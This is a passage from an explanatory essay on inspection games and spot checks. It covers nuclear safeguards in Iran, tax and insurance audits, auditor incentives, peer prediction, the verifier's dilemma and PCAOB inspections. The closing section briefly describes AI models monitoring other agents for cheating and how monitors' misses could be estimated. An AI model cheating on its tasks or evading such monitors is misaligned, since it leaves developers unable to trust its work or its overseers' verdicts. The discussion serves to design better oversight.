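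Inspectors also divide their effort unevenly among these states. Where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and then make fewer routine inspections there. It had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others as of its latest annual safeguards report, which covers 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A material balance cannot support this conclusion because it covers only declared plants.

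### Where inspectors cannot go

All of these models assume that an inspector who decides to check can do so. In Iran, inspectors have not been able to check the most important sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By September the agency had received no accountancy reports since the attacks began and had been able to visit almost none of Iran's safeguarded facilities (IAEA 2025).

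Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 17 months after the attacks, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed facilities. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and it had told Iran as early as July 2025 that this check was overdue. One enrichment plant at Isfahan has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

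A material balance requires a closing stock. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. A hypothesis test ends in an alarm or an all-clear, and the IAEA had too little data for either. For 2025 it drew no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities.

Iran's refusal of inspections is weak evidence of cheating, because a government that expects further attacks has a reason to conceal where its uranium is, whether or not it plans to build a bomb. A simple inspection game would treat the refusal as a confession, since it assumes that an innocent inspectee has nothing to lose from a check. Iran has said that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At a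 meeting of the IAEA's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Both explanations could be true. The refusal does show that the IAEA cannot force entry itself and can only report a state to its board and the United Nations.

Inspectors can also lose access through no fault of the inspected state. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented it from verifying some declared material, but it found nothing that suggested proliferation. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an early version of a protocol that exempts them from most checks, and the IAEA (2025) no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for them.

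### Which parts of the theory are in use

Safeguards inspectors use statistical methods much more than the rest of the theory. Avenhaus and Krieger call material accountancy the core of nuclear safeguards and describe the comparison of a plant's reported data with an inspector's own measurements as another large field. They warn that interim inspections are not the whole subject. In both fields, the inspector needs to know only the size of the measurement errors and the amount of material at stake, and can fix the false alarm probability in advance. Inspectors can therefore use these methods, like the sampling rule, without assigning a value to a bomb.

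Few people have found a practical use for the parts that require payoffs. An inspectorate can't calculate the best false alarm probability from a state's gains and losses, as the model with a threshold of 14.5 kg does, because it doesn't know what those gains and losses are. The equilibrium probability of diversion isn't useful as a forecast either. Avenhaus classes the treaty game as a conceptual model, which gives insight into the problem, whereas he calls the Munich ticket game operational because the transport authority can use it to decide how often to check. That distinction seems fair, since the treaty game shows why an inspectorate should publish its rules and stick to them, even if it can't supply the numbers.

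Avenhaus and Krieger report that interim inspections have become more important since the mid-1990s, when the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Analysts have responded with models of when and how thoroughly to inspect. Safeguards under the non-proliferation treaty also served as an example for later systems, including the one for chemical weapons. But Avenhaus and Krieger find that inspectorates outside nuclear safeguards have used these timing models less than the models deserve.

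They are well informed but not neutral, as they wrote their book under a German programme that supports IAEA safeguards. They blame the gap at least partly on their own profession, because analysts tend to produce solutions that are mathematically elegant but of little practical use, or that fit only a single case. Practitioners may not know which assumptions a model needs, or may change their minds while the analyst is working. For example, the best inspection dates change completely depending on whether the operator notices an inspection, and only somebody who knows the plant can say whether the operator would.

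## Audits of accounts, taxes and insurance claims

Tax authorities and insurers can read returns and claims before deciding which to check. The inspectee therefore moves first by filing a report, and the chance of a check can depend on its contents. Safeguards inspectors, by contrast, visit a plant on much the same schedule whatever the plant reports.

Reinganum and Wilde, in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, point out that tax evasion differs from other crimes, such as burglary, because taxpayers file a preliminary account of their behaviour. Because the authority sees these accounts first, auditing everybody with the same probability may be a mistake. Nobody lies to pay more tax, so the authority can ignore people who report high incomes. Low reports are harder to judge because they come both from people who earn little and from people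 who earn more and lie.

### The tax compliance game

In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) criticized earlier economic models of tax evasion for taking the audit rate as given, as Becker's analysis of crime did. In their game, the taxpayer files a return, and the tax authority reads it before deciding whether to audit. An audit always reveals the true income. The authority aims to maximize its revenue, including fines, minus the cost of audits. It cannot commit to an audit rate in advance.

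Some taxpayers are habitual compliers, who report correctly however likely an audit is. This group can include wage earners who have no real opportunity to cheat. Other taxpayers are strategic and lie when they expect to gain from it.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 taxpayers are strategic and 500 are not, and that half of each group have high incomes. A high earner owes 2,000 dollars in tax and a low earner owes 1,000 dollars. A high earner caught reporting a low income pays the full tax and a fine of 4,000 dollars. Each audit costs the authority 1,000 dollars.

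A strategic high earner who lies saves 1,000 if not audited and loses 4,000 if audited. The penalty factor b is 4, so taxpayers who care only about their average gain are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the authority audits one low report in five. An audit that exposes a lie brings in 5,000 in tax and fines, so audits break even when one low report in five is false. With 500 truthful low reports, this requires 125 false ones, so each of the 250 strategic high earners lies with probability 1/2.

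In general, if D is the tax saved by lying, F the fine, c the cost of an audit, h the share of taxpayers with high incomes and s the share who are strategic, then

p = D/(D + F) and q = c(1 − h)/(s · h · (D + F − c)).

p is the probability that the authority audits a low report, and q is the probability that a strategic high earner files one. In the example, the authority receives 625 low reports and audits 125 of them. It catches 25 high earners who filed false low reports and misses the other 100. The next table applies the formulas to some changes in the example.

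| Change | Strategic high earners who lie | False returns | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 125 | 125 |
| Fine doubles to 8,000 | 25% | 63 | 63 |
| An audit costs 1,250 | 67% | 167 | 133 |
| High earners owe 2,500 | 44% | 111 | 167 |
| All taxpayers are strategic | 25% | 125 | 125 |

A higher fine reduces cheating because the authority keeps the money, as the transport company does in Munich. If the authority cared only about how much undeclared income it discovered, the fine would affect the audit rate but not the cheating. More expensive audits lead to more cheating. They also lead to more audits, because the authority audits the same share of a larger number of low reports.

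More surprisingly, a higher tax reduces lying in equilibrium. It makes lying more tempting, but it also makes each audit more profitable, and the second effect is stronger. This result depends on the authority being free to make more audits when they are profitable. In a US Treasury paper on such models, McCubbin concludes that tax policymakers and administrators may need to coordinate closely.

The last row of the table bears on a complaint by Roscoe Egger, who ran the US Internal Revenue Service in the early 1980s, that compliance was falling because fewer people paid their taxes out of habit. In the model, revenue stays the same if all the habitual compliers turn strategic. A low report becomes more suspicious when more people might be lying, so each of them has to lie less often to keep the authority from auditing everybody. Graetz and colleagues call this conclusion provocative and warn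 against basing policy on it.

It also fails when strategic taxpayers are rare. If they made up less than a quarter of the population, too few low reports would be false to justify the cost of audits, even if every strategic high earner lied. The authority would therefore audit nobody, and all the strategic high earners would lie.

If the authority could commit to auditing one low report in five, strategic taxpayers would comply. It would make 100 audits, find no cheating, and collect 1.4 million dollars after costs instead of 1.375 million. The gain is smaller than in the earlier inspection example because fines already compensate this authority for much of the cheating.

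### When the authority runs short of audits

Suppose the budget of the authority in the example covers only 100 of the 125 audits it needs. With half of the strategic high earners lying, it can then audit fewer than one in five low reports, so the other half start lying too. This raises the number of low reports to 750 and lowers the risk of an audit to 13%. The budget cut saves 25,000 dollars but loses about 83,000 in taxes and fines.

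Each additional cheat makes the others safer, because the same number of audits has to cover more low reports. Graetz and colleagues suggest this as an economic explanation for the survey finding that people who know other tax evaders are more likely to evade tax themselves. Psychologists and sociologists had usually attributed this finding to attitudes, and both explanations fit the surveys.

The complete collapse happens largely because the model allows only two levels of income. Reinganum and Wilde also analysed a version with a whole range of incomes, in which taxpayers choose how much to hide. A tight budget then increases cheating but doesn't make everyone cheat as much as possible. In one equilibrium, the authority audits low reports more often than high ones, and everybody understates their income, but people with higher incomes do so by less. This result applies among taxpayers who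 otherwise look alike to the authority, such as people in the same trade.

To use any of these models, an authority must know how often returns are false, and ordinary audits are a biased sample because they concentrate on suspicious returns. The Internal Revenue Service has also run line-by-line audits of a random sample of taxpayers, mainly to learn which returns to select in future. Di Porto and co-authors tried to estimate evasion without random audits, by fitting an auditing game to Italian data on ordinary audits. They also calculated the loss from the authority's inability to commit to an audit policy in advance.

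### Checking loans and insurance claims

Lenders and insurers can write their audit policy into a contract. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked what terms such a contract should have if only one side knows the outcome and the other must pay to learn it.

If a borrower promises to pay 50 when a project earns 100 and 40 when it earns 80, and the lender never checks, the borrower will always report 80. So the payment must be the same for all reports that the lender doesn't check. For reports that the lender does check, the payment plus the cost of the check must be less than this fixed sum, or the borrower would never ask for a check. Townsend shows that under certain assumptions the best contract has a fixed repayment, and the lender checks only when the borrower reports a result below some level, as in an ordinary loan where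 bankruptcy serves as the audit.

The same mathematics describes an insurance policy with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. The customer doesn't claim for losses below the deductible, so the insurer doesn't have to verify them, and it checks every claim for a larger loss.

An insurer can keep customers honest without checking every claim. Suppose a customer claims 8,000 dollars for a burglary, and someone caught inventing a burglary loses 12,000. The penalty factor is 1.5, so checking 40% of claims at random is enough to deter a customer who cares only about the average result. If a check costs 500 dollars, the average cost per claim falls from 500 to 200. Townsend himself used an example with two possible outcomes to prove that random checks can leave both sides better off, and called this a major criticism of the fixed rule.

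Heavier penalties allow fewer checks. In Townsend's model, if being left with nothing is bad enough for the borrower, the lender can make checks as rare as it likes. Graetz and colleagues repeat a joke that the economics of crime usually recommends hanging with probability zero. Real penalties have limits, and in their own game the tax and fine together cannot exceed the taxpayer's income.

In 1989 Mookherjee and Png extended the argument, showing that under very general conditions an authority that can commit should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. The reward helps because a liar can never collect it. In the burglary example, the insurer could pay 7,000 on claims it doesn't check and about 9,700 on those it checks and confirms. Honest customers would still receive 8,000 on average, but an unchecked false claim would gain only 7,000, so checking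 37% of claims would be enough to deter false ones. The insurer can't widen the gap between the two payments very far, because people buy insurance to avoid depending on luck.

Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, found a similar pattern in the best insurance contract for a customer whose dislike of a given risk does not depend on wealth. Once the damage is large enough for the insurer to pay anything, every claim carries an ordinary deductible, and an unverified claim also carries an extra one that shrinks towards zero as the damage grows.

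A fixed threshold for tax audits also gives taxpayers a safe amount to report. If the authority audited every return below 30,000 dollars and no others, everybody who earned more than that would report 30,000. A random audit rate that falls gradually as reported income rises removes that safe amount.

The insurer or authority may also face a cap on the number of checks. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study an authority that divides a budget, such as grant money, among applicants who all want as much as possible, and can check only some of them. In the best scheme, the authority targets random audits at certain applicants. Because audits are scarce, it also distorts the amounts it hands out to keep the others honest.

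All of these contracts need the commitment that Graetz and colleagues rule out and that Khalil's buyer lacks.

### The auditor and the client

A company's auditor must consider honest mistakes as well as lies, and the client's effort affects how many mistakes there are. Auditors traditionally regard the chance of a misstatement before the audit as a property of the company, called inherent risk, and estimate it from experience with similar companies. Cook (1996), in *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process*, objects that this treats the audit as a sampling problem and ignores the managers' interest in the result and their power to influence it.

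Fellingham and Newman added the client to the model in 1985. *Optimal dynamic auditing based on game theory* (Anastasopoulos and Asteriou, 2019) describes their approach, in which the client chooses between high and low effort to eliminate misstatements, and the auditor chooses between high and low effort to find them.

In a made-up example of such a game, high effort costs the client 2 and prevents all serious errors. Low effort leaves a serious error in the accounts half of the time, and the client loses 8 if the auditor finds it. An extended audit costs the auditor 3 and always finds any serious error. A missed error costs the auditor 12 in damages.

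If the auditor always extended the audit, the client would always make the effort, and the extended audits would be a waste. If the auditor never extended it, the client would never make the effort. In equilibrium, the auditor extends half of all audits, the client makes the effort half the time, and a quarter of the accounts contain an error before the audit. In Fellingham and Newman's model, too, always extending the audit and reporting truthfully is never an equilibrium.

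Now suppose the auditor treats the error rate as fixed, although it depends partly on the audits. After several years of thorough audits, the auditor has found errors in only 10% of accounts. Skipping the extended audit would lose the auditor 1.2 per client on average, which is less than 3, so the auditor skips it everywhere. Once clients notice, they stop making the effort, half of the accounts contain errors, and the auditor loses 6 per client.

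Penalties can mislead a regulator in the same way. If the client's loss from a discovered error doubles to 16, the auditor needs to extend only a quarter of audits. The error rate before the audit stays at 25%, as Tsebelis would predict, but the share of accounts with an undetected error rises from 12.5% to about 19%. Doubling the auditor's damages works better because the auditor still extends half of all audits, but clients make the effort more often, and the error rate before the audit falls to 12.5%.

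A higher penalty meant to encourage hard work can also be counterproductive in Cook's more detailed models. When fraud and honest errors occur together, measures that leave fewer errors undetected may leave more fraud undetected. Making in-depth tests cheaper reduces fraud in his example, but making routine tests cheaper may increase it. Some costs lead to several equilibria, so even an auditor who knew all the payoffs might be unable to calculate a single figure for the risk.

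*Financial Statement Audits, a Game of Chicken?* includes both ethical and unethical clients. The auditor wants to spend as little effort as possible on the ethical ones, so the unethical ones can profit from misreporting. They hide among honest clients much as tax evaders hide among people with low incomes.

In the example above, if the client always made the effort and the auditor never extended the audit, the auditor would save 3 and the client would lose nothing. In laboratory tests of Fellingham and Newman's model, many players cooperated in this way, although doing so is not an equilibrium. An auditor's shareholders and regulators might object to such an arrangement, because nobody would be checking whether the client kept to it.

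### Whether auditors expect clients to adapt

Modern auditors follow a risk-based approach and spend most of their time on the accounts most likely to be wrong. A manager who knows this can put a false figure where nobody will look. Suppose an auditor can test either customer debts, where mistakes are common, or property records, where they are rare, each year. If a manager who is caught loses four times what an undetected one gains, testing the property records in one year out of five, chosen at random, is enough to deter fraud there, and the auditor can test the debts in the other four.

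The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The American standard AS 2301 has a similar requirement. Its examples include testing accounts that the auditor would otherwise leave out because the amounts or the risks are small, and carrying out some procedures unannounced. Neither standard specifies how often auditors must do this, so an audit firm could comply with far fewer surprise checks than deterrence requires.

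In *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, Bowlin (2011) tested in the laboratory whether participants acting as auditors recognize the strategic risk of fraud on their own. These participants divided limited resources among several accounts, while others played managers, who could override the correct figures. The accounts differed in how likely they were to contain errors the manager had not caused.

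Without prompting, the auditors concentrated on the accounts with a high risk of ordinary error and neglected those with a low risk. The managers took advantage of this and overrode the low-risk accounts more often. Bowlin asked some auditors to predict what managers would expect them to do, and how managers would respond. According to Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, these auditors used more resources in total, and almost all of the increase went to the low-risk accounts. The prompt had much the same relative effect whether auditors had many resources or few, so a larger budget would not have replaced it.

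The managers' behaviour is the most useful part of the experiment, because it confirms that people exploit a predictable audit without being taught to. The game was much simpler than a real audit, though, and a professional might have learned from experience what the participants missed.

Emory Business' *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?* (2012) describes research in which practising auditors with better access to information about a material weakness designed worse audit programmes. The changes they proposed were inefficient and did little to detect the fraud. So telling auditors about a risk may help less than asking them, as Bowlin did, how the client will respond.

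Managers may also react to how they think auditors reason. The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* (2025) describes research in which managers learned either that auditors considered how managers might manipulate the accounts or that auditors also anticipated managers' reactions to the audit plan. In both cases managers were less likely to commit fraud than when auditors only followed standard procedures, but those who still committed fraud put more effort into hiding it.

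Chez Sealy, one of the researchers, says that auditors could get this benefit without spending much more time or money. That may be true for a while, but signaling without doing extra work is like announcing an inspection rate that nobody can check, and managers who deal with the same auditor every year have time to learn that the extra work isn't being done. A firm also couldn't judge the signal by counting the frauds it finds, since the count would fall both when managers gave up fraud and when they hid it better.

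## Spot checks on people who grade, audit or screen

The inspectee can also be an evaluator, such as an auditor, whose violation is a careless or false judgment. For example, a teaching assistant may grade an essay after reading one page, or an airport security officer may pass a bag after a glance at the X-ray. The usual remedy is a spot check, which compares one randomly chosen judgment with a trusted answer, such as the professor's own grade.

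A careless judgment may be right by luck, so a spot check can miss it. Let c be the cost of judging an item carefully, L the evaluator's loss when a spot check finds a wrong judgment, and g the chance that a careless judgment is right. If careful judgments are always right, carelessness saves c and loses L with probability p(1 − g). Careful work is therefore worthwhile if the share of judgments checked, p, is at least

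p = c/((1 − g) · L).

Suppose grading an essay carefully takes a student effort worth 1 euro, and the student loses 5 euros if a check exposes a wrong grade. If careless grades were always wrong, checking 20% of them would be enough. This is the same rate as in the single encounter with a penalty factor of 4, because a careless student who is caught loses 5 euros but has saved 1, for a net loss of 4. If the only grades are pass and fail, and a careless grade is right half the time, the rate doubles to 40%.

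Careful graders also make mistakes. If they match the trusted grade with probability a, the condition becomes p = c/((a − g) · L). When a is 90%, the professor has to check half of all grades.

Spot checks work badly when one answer is much more common than the other. If 80% of the essays deserve to pass, a student who passes everything without reading is right 80% of the time, and careful work improves this by only ten percentage points. Even checking every grade would then work only if the loss were at least 10 euros.

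Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use a scoring rule that reduces this problem. A student gains a point when their grade for an essay matches the trusted grade, but loses a point when their grade for another essay matches the trusted grade for an unrelated one. A student who passes every essay gains a point 80% of the time and loses one equally often, so they average zero. A careful grader with 90% accuracy averages about 0.26 points, so at 5 euros a point, checking 78% of the grades is enough.

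### Rewards for agreeing with other graders

Trusted answers are expensive, so many researchers have tried to do without them by comparing evaluators with each other, an approach known as peer prediction. The simplest scheme pays a student 5 euros whenever their grade matches another student's grade for the same essay.

Suppose again that half of the essays deserve to pass. Two careful students, each right 90% of the time, agree on 82% of essays. If everyone else is careful, a careful student earns 4.10 euros per essay, or 3.10 after subtracting 1 euro for effort, while a careless one earns 2.50. Honest grading is therefore an equilibrium even when there are no trusted grades to compare against.

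But this isn't the only equilibrium. Gao and colleagues assume that students can also see something about each essay at no cost, such as its length or formatting. In the simplest version of their model, all students see the same thing, and it is unrelated to quality. If everybody passes the neatly formatted essays and fails the rest, they always agree and earn the full 5 euros without reading anything.

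Some peer schemes reward unsurprising agreement less, which stops students from passing every essay. This doesn't stop them from grading on formatting instead of quality, because formatting also varies from essay to essay. Gao and colleagues prove that if a scheme uses only the students' reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how those reports should be distributed, it can't guarantee that honest grading is the equilibrium with the highest reward. Such a scheme can't distinguish reports of quality from reports of something else the students can all see.

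A professor with some trusted grades could combine the two methods. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes, both of which pay for matching the trusted grade if there is one. If there isn't, one scheme pays a fixed sum and the other pays for agreement with a peer. With a fixed sum, the students in the example grade carefully if the professor checks half of the essays. With peer rewards, each student's average earnings per essay are

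all grade carefully: 4.5p + 4.1(1 − p) − 1

all go by the formatting: 2.5p + 5(1 − p).

Careful grading leaves the students better off only if p is above 66%. Even then, a student who expects everyone else to grade by the formatting will do the same, unless p is above 78%. In a class with 200 essays, the professor would need 100 trusted grades with the fixed payment. With peer rewards, the professor would need 131 to make careful grading the more attractive equilibrium and 156 to rule out grading by the formatting.

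Peer rewards raise the number of trusted answers needed because they reward students for staying with the shortcut. The spot checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort the shortcut saves. With a fixed reward, it makes no difference to a student what the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer rewards never lowers this number if, without checks, the shortcut would earn a larger reward than honesty even when honesty took no effort. They show that, under fairly natural assumptions, this condition holds for every peer scheme of this general kind that they know of.

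This standard is demanding because it requires honest grading to be at least as good for every student as the shortcut. If students would grade honestly whenever doing so was an equilibrium, peer rewards would need no trusted grades. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. They report that their own system of spot checks with fixed payments worked well over three years in a large class.

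### The case for peer agreement

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It objects to three assumptions in the model: that evaluators earn a separate payment for each item, that the payments are fixed in size, and that everybody who makes no effort sees exactly the same thing.

The number of checks needed does depend on the stakes. In the example, if a match with the trusted grade pays 50 euros instead of 5, checking 5% of the essays is enough. But larger payments don't solve the problem in the combined scheme, which also pays for peer agreement. If both payments are 50 euros, the professor has to check 34% of the essays before honest grading pays better than the shortcut.

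Xu and colleagues favour tournaments, which rank evaluators by their scores and pay them by rank, over paying each evaluator separately. A tournament pays out the same total whether or not the students read the essays, so as a group they earn nothing extra by skipping the reading. But skipping it would still save them effort, and a student who started reading would agree less often with the others and fall in the ranking.

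Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches by asking what share of tasks a spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate evaluators as well as a given peer scheme. They simulated 50 evaluators and 500 tasks, with five evaluators on each task. When the aim was to sustain effort of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, paying evaluators for simple agreement with their peers did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Peer schemes did much worse at sustaining low effort, because the evaluators' peers were then mostly guessing.

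The simulated evaluators guessed independently, so they had no shortcut to share. The result is good evidence for peer schemes in such cases, such as labelling blurred photographs when only the subject could lead people to agree. But the objection about formatting remains unanswered, and Xu and colleagues call it potentially very strong because signals that are easy to judge are common in practice. People who rate chatbot answers can more easily judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

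Researchers have since looked for schemes that still work despite such signals. Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme rewards careful evaluators for predicting what careless ones will say, which works if careful people can also see what the careless ones see. De Alfaro and colleagues arrange students in layers. Trusted grades keep the top layer honest, and students in each lower layer earn rewards by agreeing with students above them. Honest grading is the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough reason to be honest, but every student must know which layer they are in. Layering seems the more promising way to reduce the need for trusted grades, because the students at the top have no peers to coordinate with.

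### The verifier's dilemma

The evaluators discussed so far grade every item. Many others only have to object when something is wrong, and staying silent takes no effort. If errors are rare, an evaluator who stays silent without looking will nearly always be right.

A common answer is to pay evaluators for each error they find. Suppose checking an item costs 1 euro and finding an error pays 50. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 2% of items contain an error. If errors become rarer than that, evaluators stop checking, people who gain from errors notice, and errors become more common again. As in the single encounter, the error rate settles where checking just breaks even. Raising the reward to 500 euros lowers that rate to 0.2% but does not eliminate errors.

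Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. According to Truebit, a company that works on outsourced computation, the idea goes back to a 2015 paper by its founder Jason Teutsch with Luu, Kulkarni and Saxena. The paper is about cryptocurrencies, in which computers called miners compete to add new transactions to a shared ledger. Miners are supposed to check each other's transactions without pay, but a miner who spends time on this falls behind. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a temporary disruption of the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

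Later systems have the same structure. *opML* (2024) describes one that runs machine-learning programs and lets anyone challenge a result. In its equilibrium, too, cheating and checking both happen at random. *It Takes Two* (2024) concludes that penalties alone can reduce cheating but not eliminate it.

The practical importance of the dilemma is less certain. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) examined services that process cryptocurrency transactions in batches and accept each batch unless someone objects. It found that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem, because a central operator still put the batches together. It also found that compulsory checks at random times would save little compared with checking every batch.

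### Planting known errors

The other remedy is to make sure that there is always something to find. If the organiser secretly plants an error in a share f of the items and pays a reward R for finding one, checking pays when

f · R > c.

With a reward of 50 euros and a cost of 1 euro, planting errors in slightly more than 2% of items gives the evaluator a reason to check even if nobody else ever makes an error. The error rate without planting was also 2%, but the organiser knows where the planted errors are and can correct any that evaluators miss, while a cheat's missed errors stay in place.

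Teutsch and Reitwießner built Truebit's original design on this idea. Their system lets users pay strangers to run computations that are too large for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network to repeat. They argue that paying people to check doesn't ensure that they do, and that people won't check for the sake of a reward for finding errors if they expect to find none. So about once in every thousand tasks, the system forces the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer. Whoever finds it wins a jackpot, which has to be at least a thousand times the cost of checking one task.

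This system needs little computation to get a trusted answer. When a checker disputes a result, the two sides narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the computation, until the network has only one step to check. If each round halves the disputed part, a computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. A checker who raises a false alarm has to pay for the process, which stops checkers from challenging everything in the hope of a jackpot.

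The jackpots create a new reason to cheat. Suppose the deposit forfeited for a wrong answer is worth 10 units of currency and the expected jackpot is 1,000. Someone could submit a wrong answer on purpose, challenge it under another name and gain 990. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore require deposits larger than the expected jackpot. They also estimate that users would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the cost of a task to fund the checks. Having a second person repeat every task would add only about 100%, but on an anonymous network one cheat could pose as both people.

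These figures come from reasoning about incentives, and Teutsch and Reitwießner expected that the right charge would have to be found partly by experiment. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) argues that checkers might still be tempted not to look. It proposes giving each task to several people, who must all submit an answer, and starting a dispute if the answers differ. Outsiders can also challenge a result. This scheme again relies partly on peer agreement. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), Arbitrum, another Ethereum service, penalises inattention instead. Arbitrum issues challenges that checkers must answer whether or not there is an error.

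Attackers took about $26.6 million from Truebit in January 2026 by exploiting an old program to buy the company's tokens cheaply (The Block, *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit*, 2026). The theft is therefore weak evidence about whether forced errors keep checkers attentive.

Airports plant errors too. Weapons and bombs rarely turn up in baggage, so many airports insert X-ray images of them into the pictures of real bags. The practice, called threat image projection, is compulsory in many countries. Airports also use it to identify screening officers who miss too many threats, because real threats are far too rare to measure an officer's detection rate. If an officer has seen 100 fake threats and missed 20, their true detection rate for such images is probably between 72% and 88%.

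The estimate carries over to real threats only if the fakes look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had officers rate a sample of the images, because some contain visual flaws or show implausible situations. An officer who has learned to recognise the flaws can catch the fakes without searching the bag properly. The study measured how realistic the images looked, not whether they help officers find real weapons. To measure that, an airport could send testers through with disguised weapons and compare checkpoints that use the images with checkpoints that don't.

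### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Under its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it visits firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some finished audits, read parts of the working papers and interview the people who did the work. The firm cannot influence which audits they choose, but it can reply to a finding before the PCAOB publishes it.

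PCAOB inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk. At Deloitte, one of the Big Four audit firms, they reviewed 64 audits in 2025, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). They selected 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics chose the other four. In three of the 64, they concluded that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a finding doesn't necessarily mean that the audited company's accounts were wrong.

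The random part gives auditors of apparently safe companies some reason to be careful, but perhaps not much. If a firm had 800 clients, 12 random picks would give each a 1.5% chance of inspection. By the spot-check condition, the auditor's loss from a finding would then have to be about 67 times the gain from carelessness, even if inspectors always recognised careless work.

As in customs, random picks could also show what the targeting misses, but there are few of them. In 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in nine of Deloitte's 42 risk-based selections and three of the other 14, or 21% of each group. In 2024 and 2025, all such findings came from the risk-based selections. But there were only 24 random picks in those two years, and even if one in nine of Deloitte's audits were deficient, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none in a sample that small.

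Firms seem to respond to inspections. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) attributes the improvement to more work on site, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and larger central teams for audit quality. This is the regulator's own account, based on its inspections and talks with the firms, and it includes no comparison with uninspected firms.

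In 2025 the share fell to 8%. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives rates of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. Ernst & Young's rate had been 37% two years earlier. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), calculates that the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. It puts the probability of a fall this large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

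The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient towards the largest firms. The government had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and the board can remove findings from a draft report if a firm objects. The post calls this explanation speculative because the process is confidential. Inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two smaller firms in the same group. This is evidence against a general loss of interest, but not against leniency towards the largest firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which presents the profession's view, says that inspections help strengthen audits but that their results may not be representative of a firm's work.

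Planted errors could help settle the question. The regulator could give its current inspectors old working papers with known deficiencies, disguised as new papers, and see how many of the deficiencies they report. That would test the inspectors but not the board, which could still remove findings afterwards. Publishing the number of findings before and after the firms' objections would reveal any removals, if the law allowed it.

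The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each audit firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could allow the regulator to inspect more audits. It might also improve the targeting, because firms know more about their clients than the regulator does. But if firms expect high risk ratings to attract inspectors, they have a reason to rate their clients as safe. The regulator would then need to do more random checks on audits of clients rated as safe.

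## Spot checks on AI evaluators

AI developers increasingly use one model to grade the work of another, because having people read all of it would be too slow and expensive. The grading model may rate answers for accuracy, flag harmful ones, or watch a software agent for signs of cheating. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. People, or a system they trust more, can then recheck a small random share of the verdicts.

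In its own tests, AISI used an AI monitor to find attempts at cheating. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI compared its results with examples that people had identified by hand. This comparison was not a spot check, and it can't count cheating that the people also missed. A spot check on a random sample of all the transcripts could count such cases, if someone read the sample carefully enough.

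The table maps the inspection game onto this setting.

| Part of the game | Teaching assistant | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | The professor | The developer, or a trusted system |
| Inspectee | The student who grades | The model that grades |
| Violation | A careless grade | A verdict worse than the model could have given |
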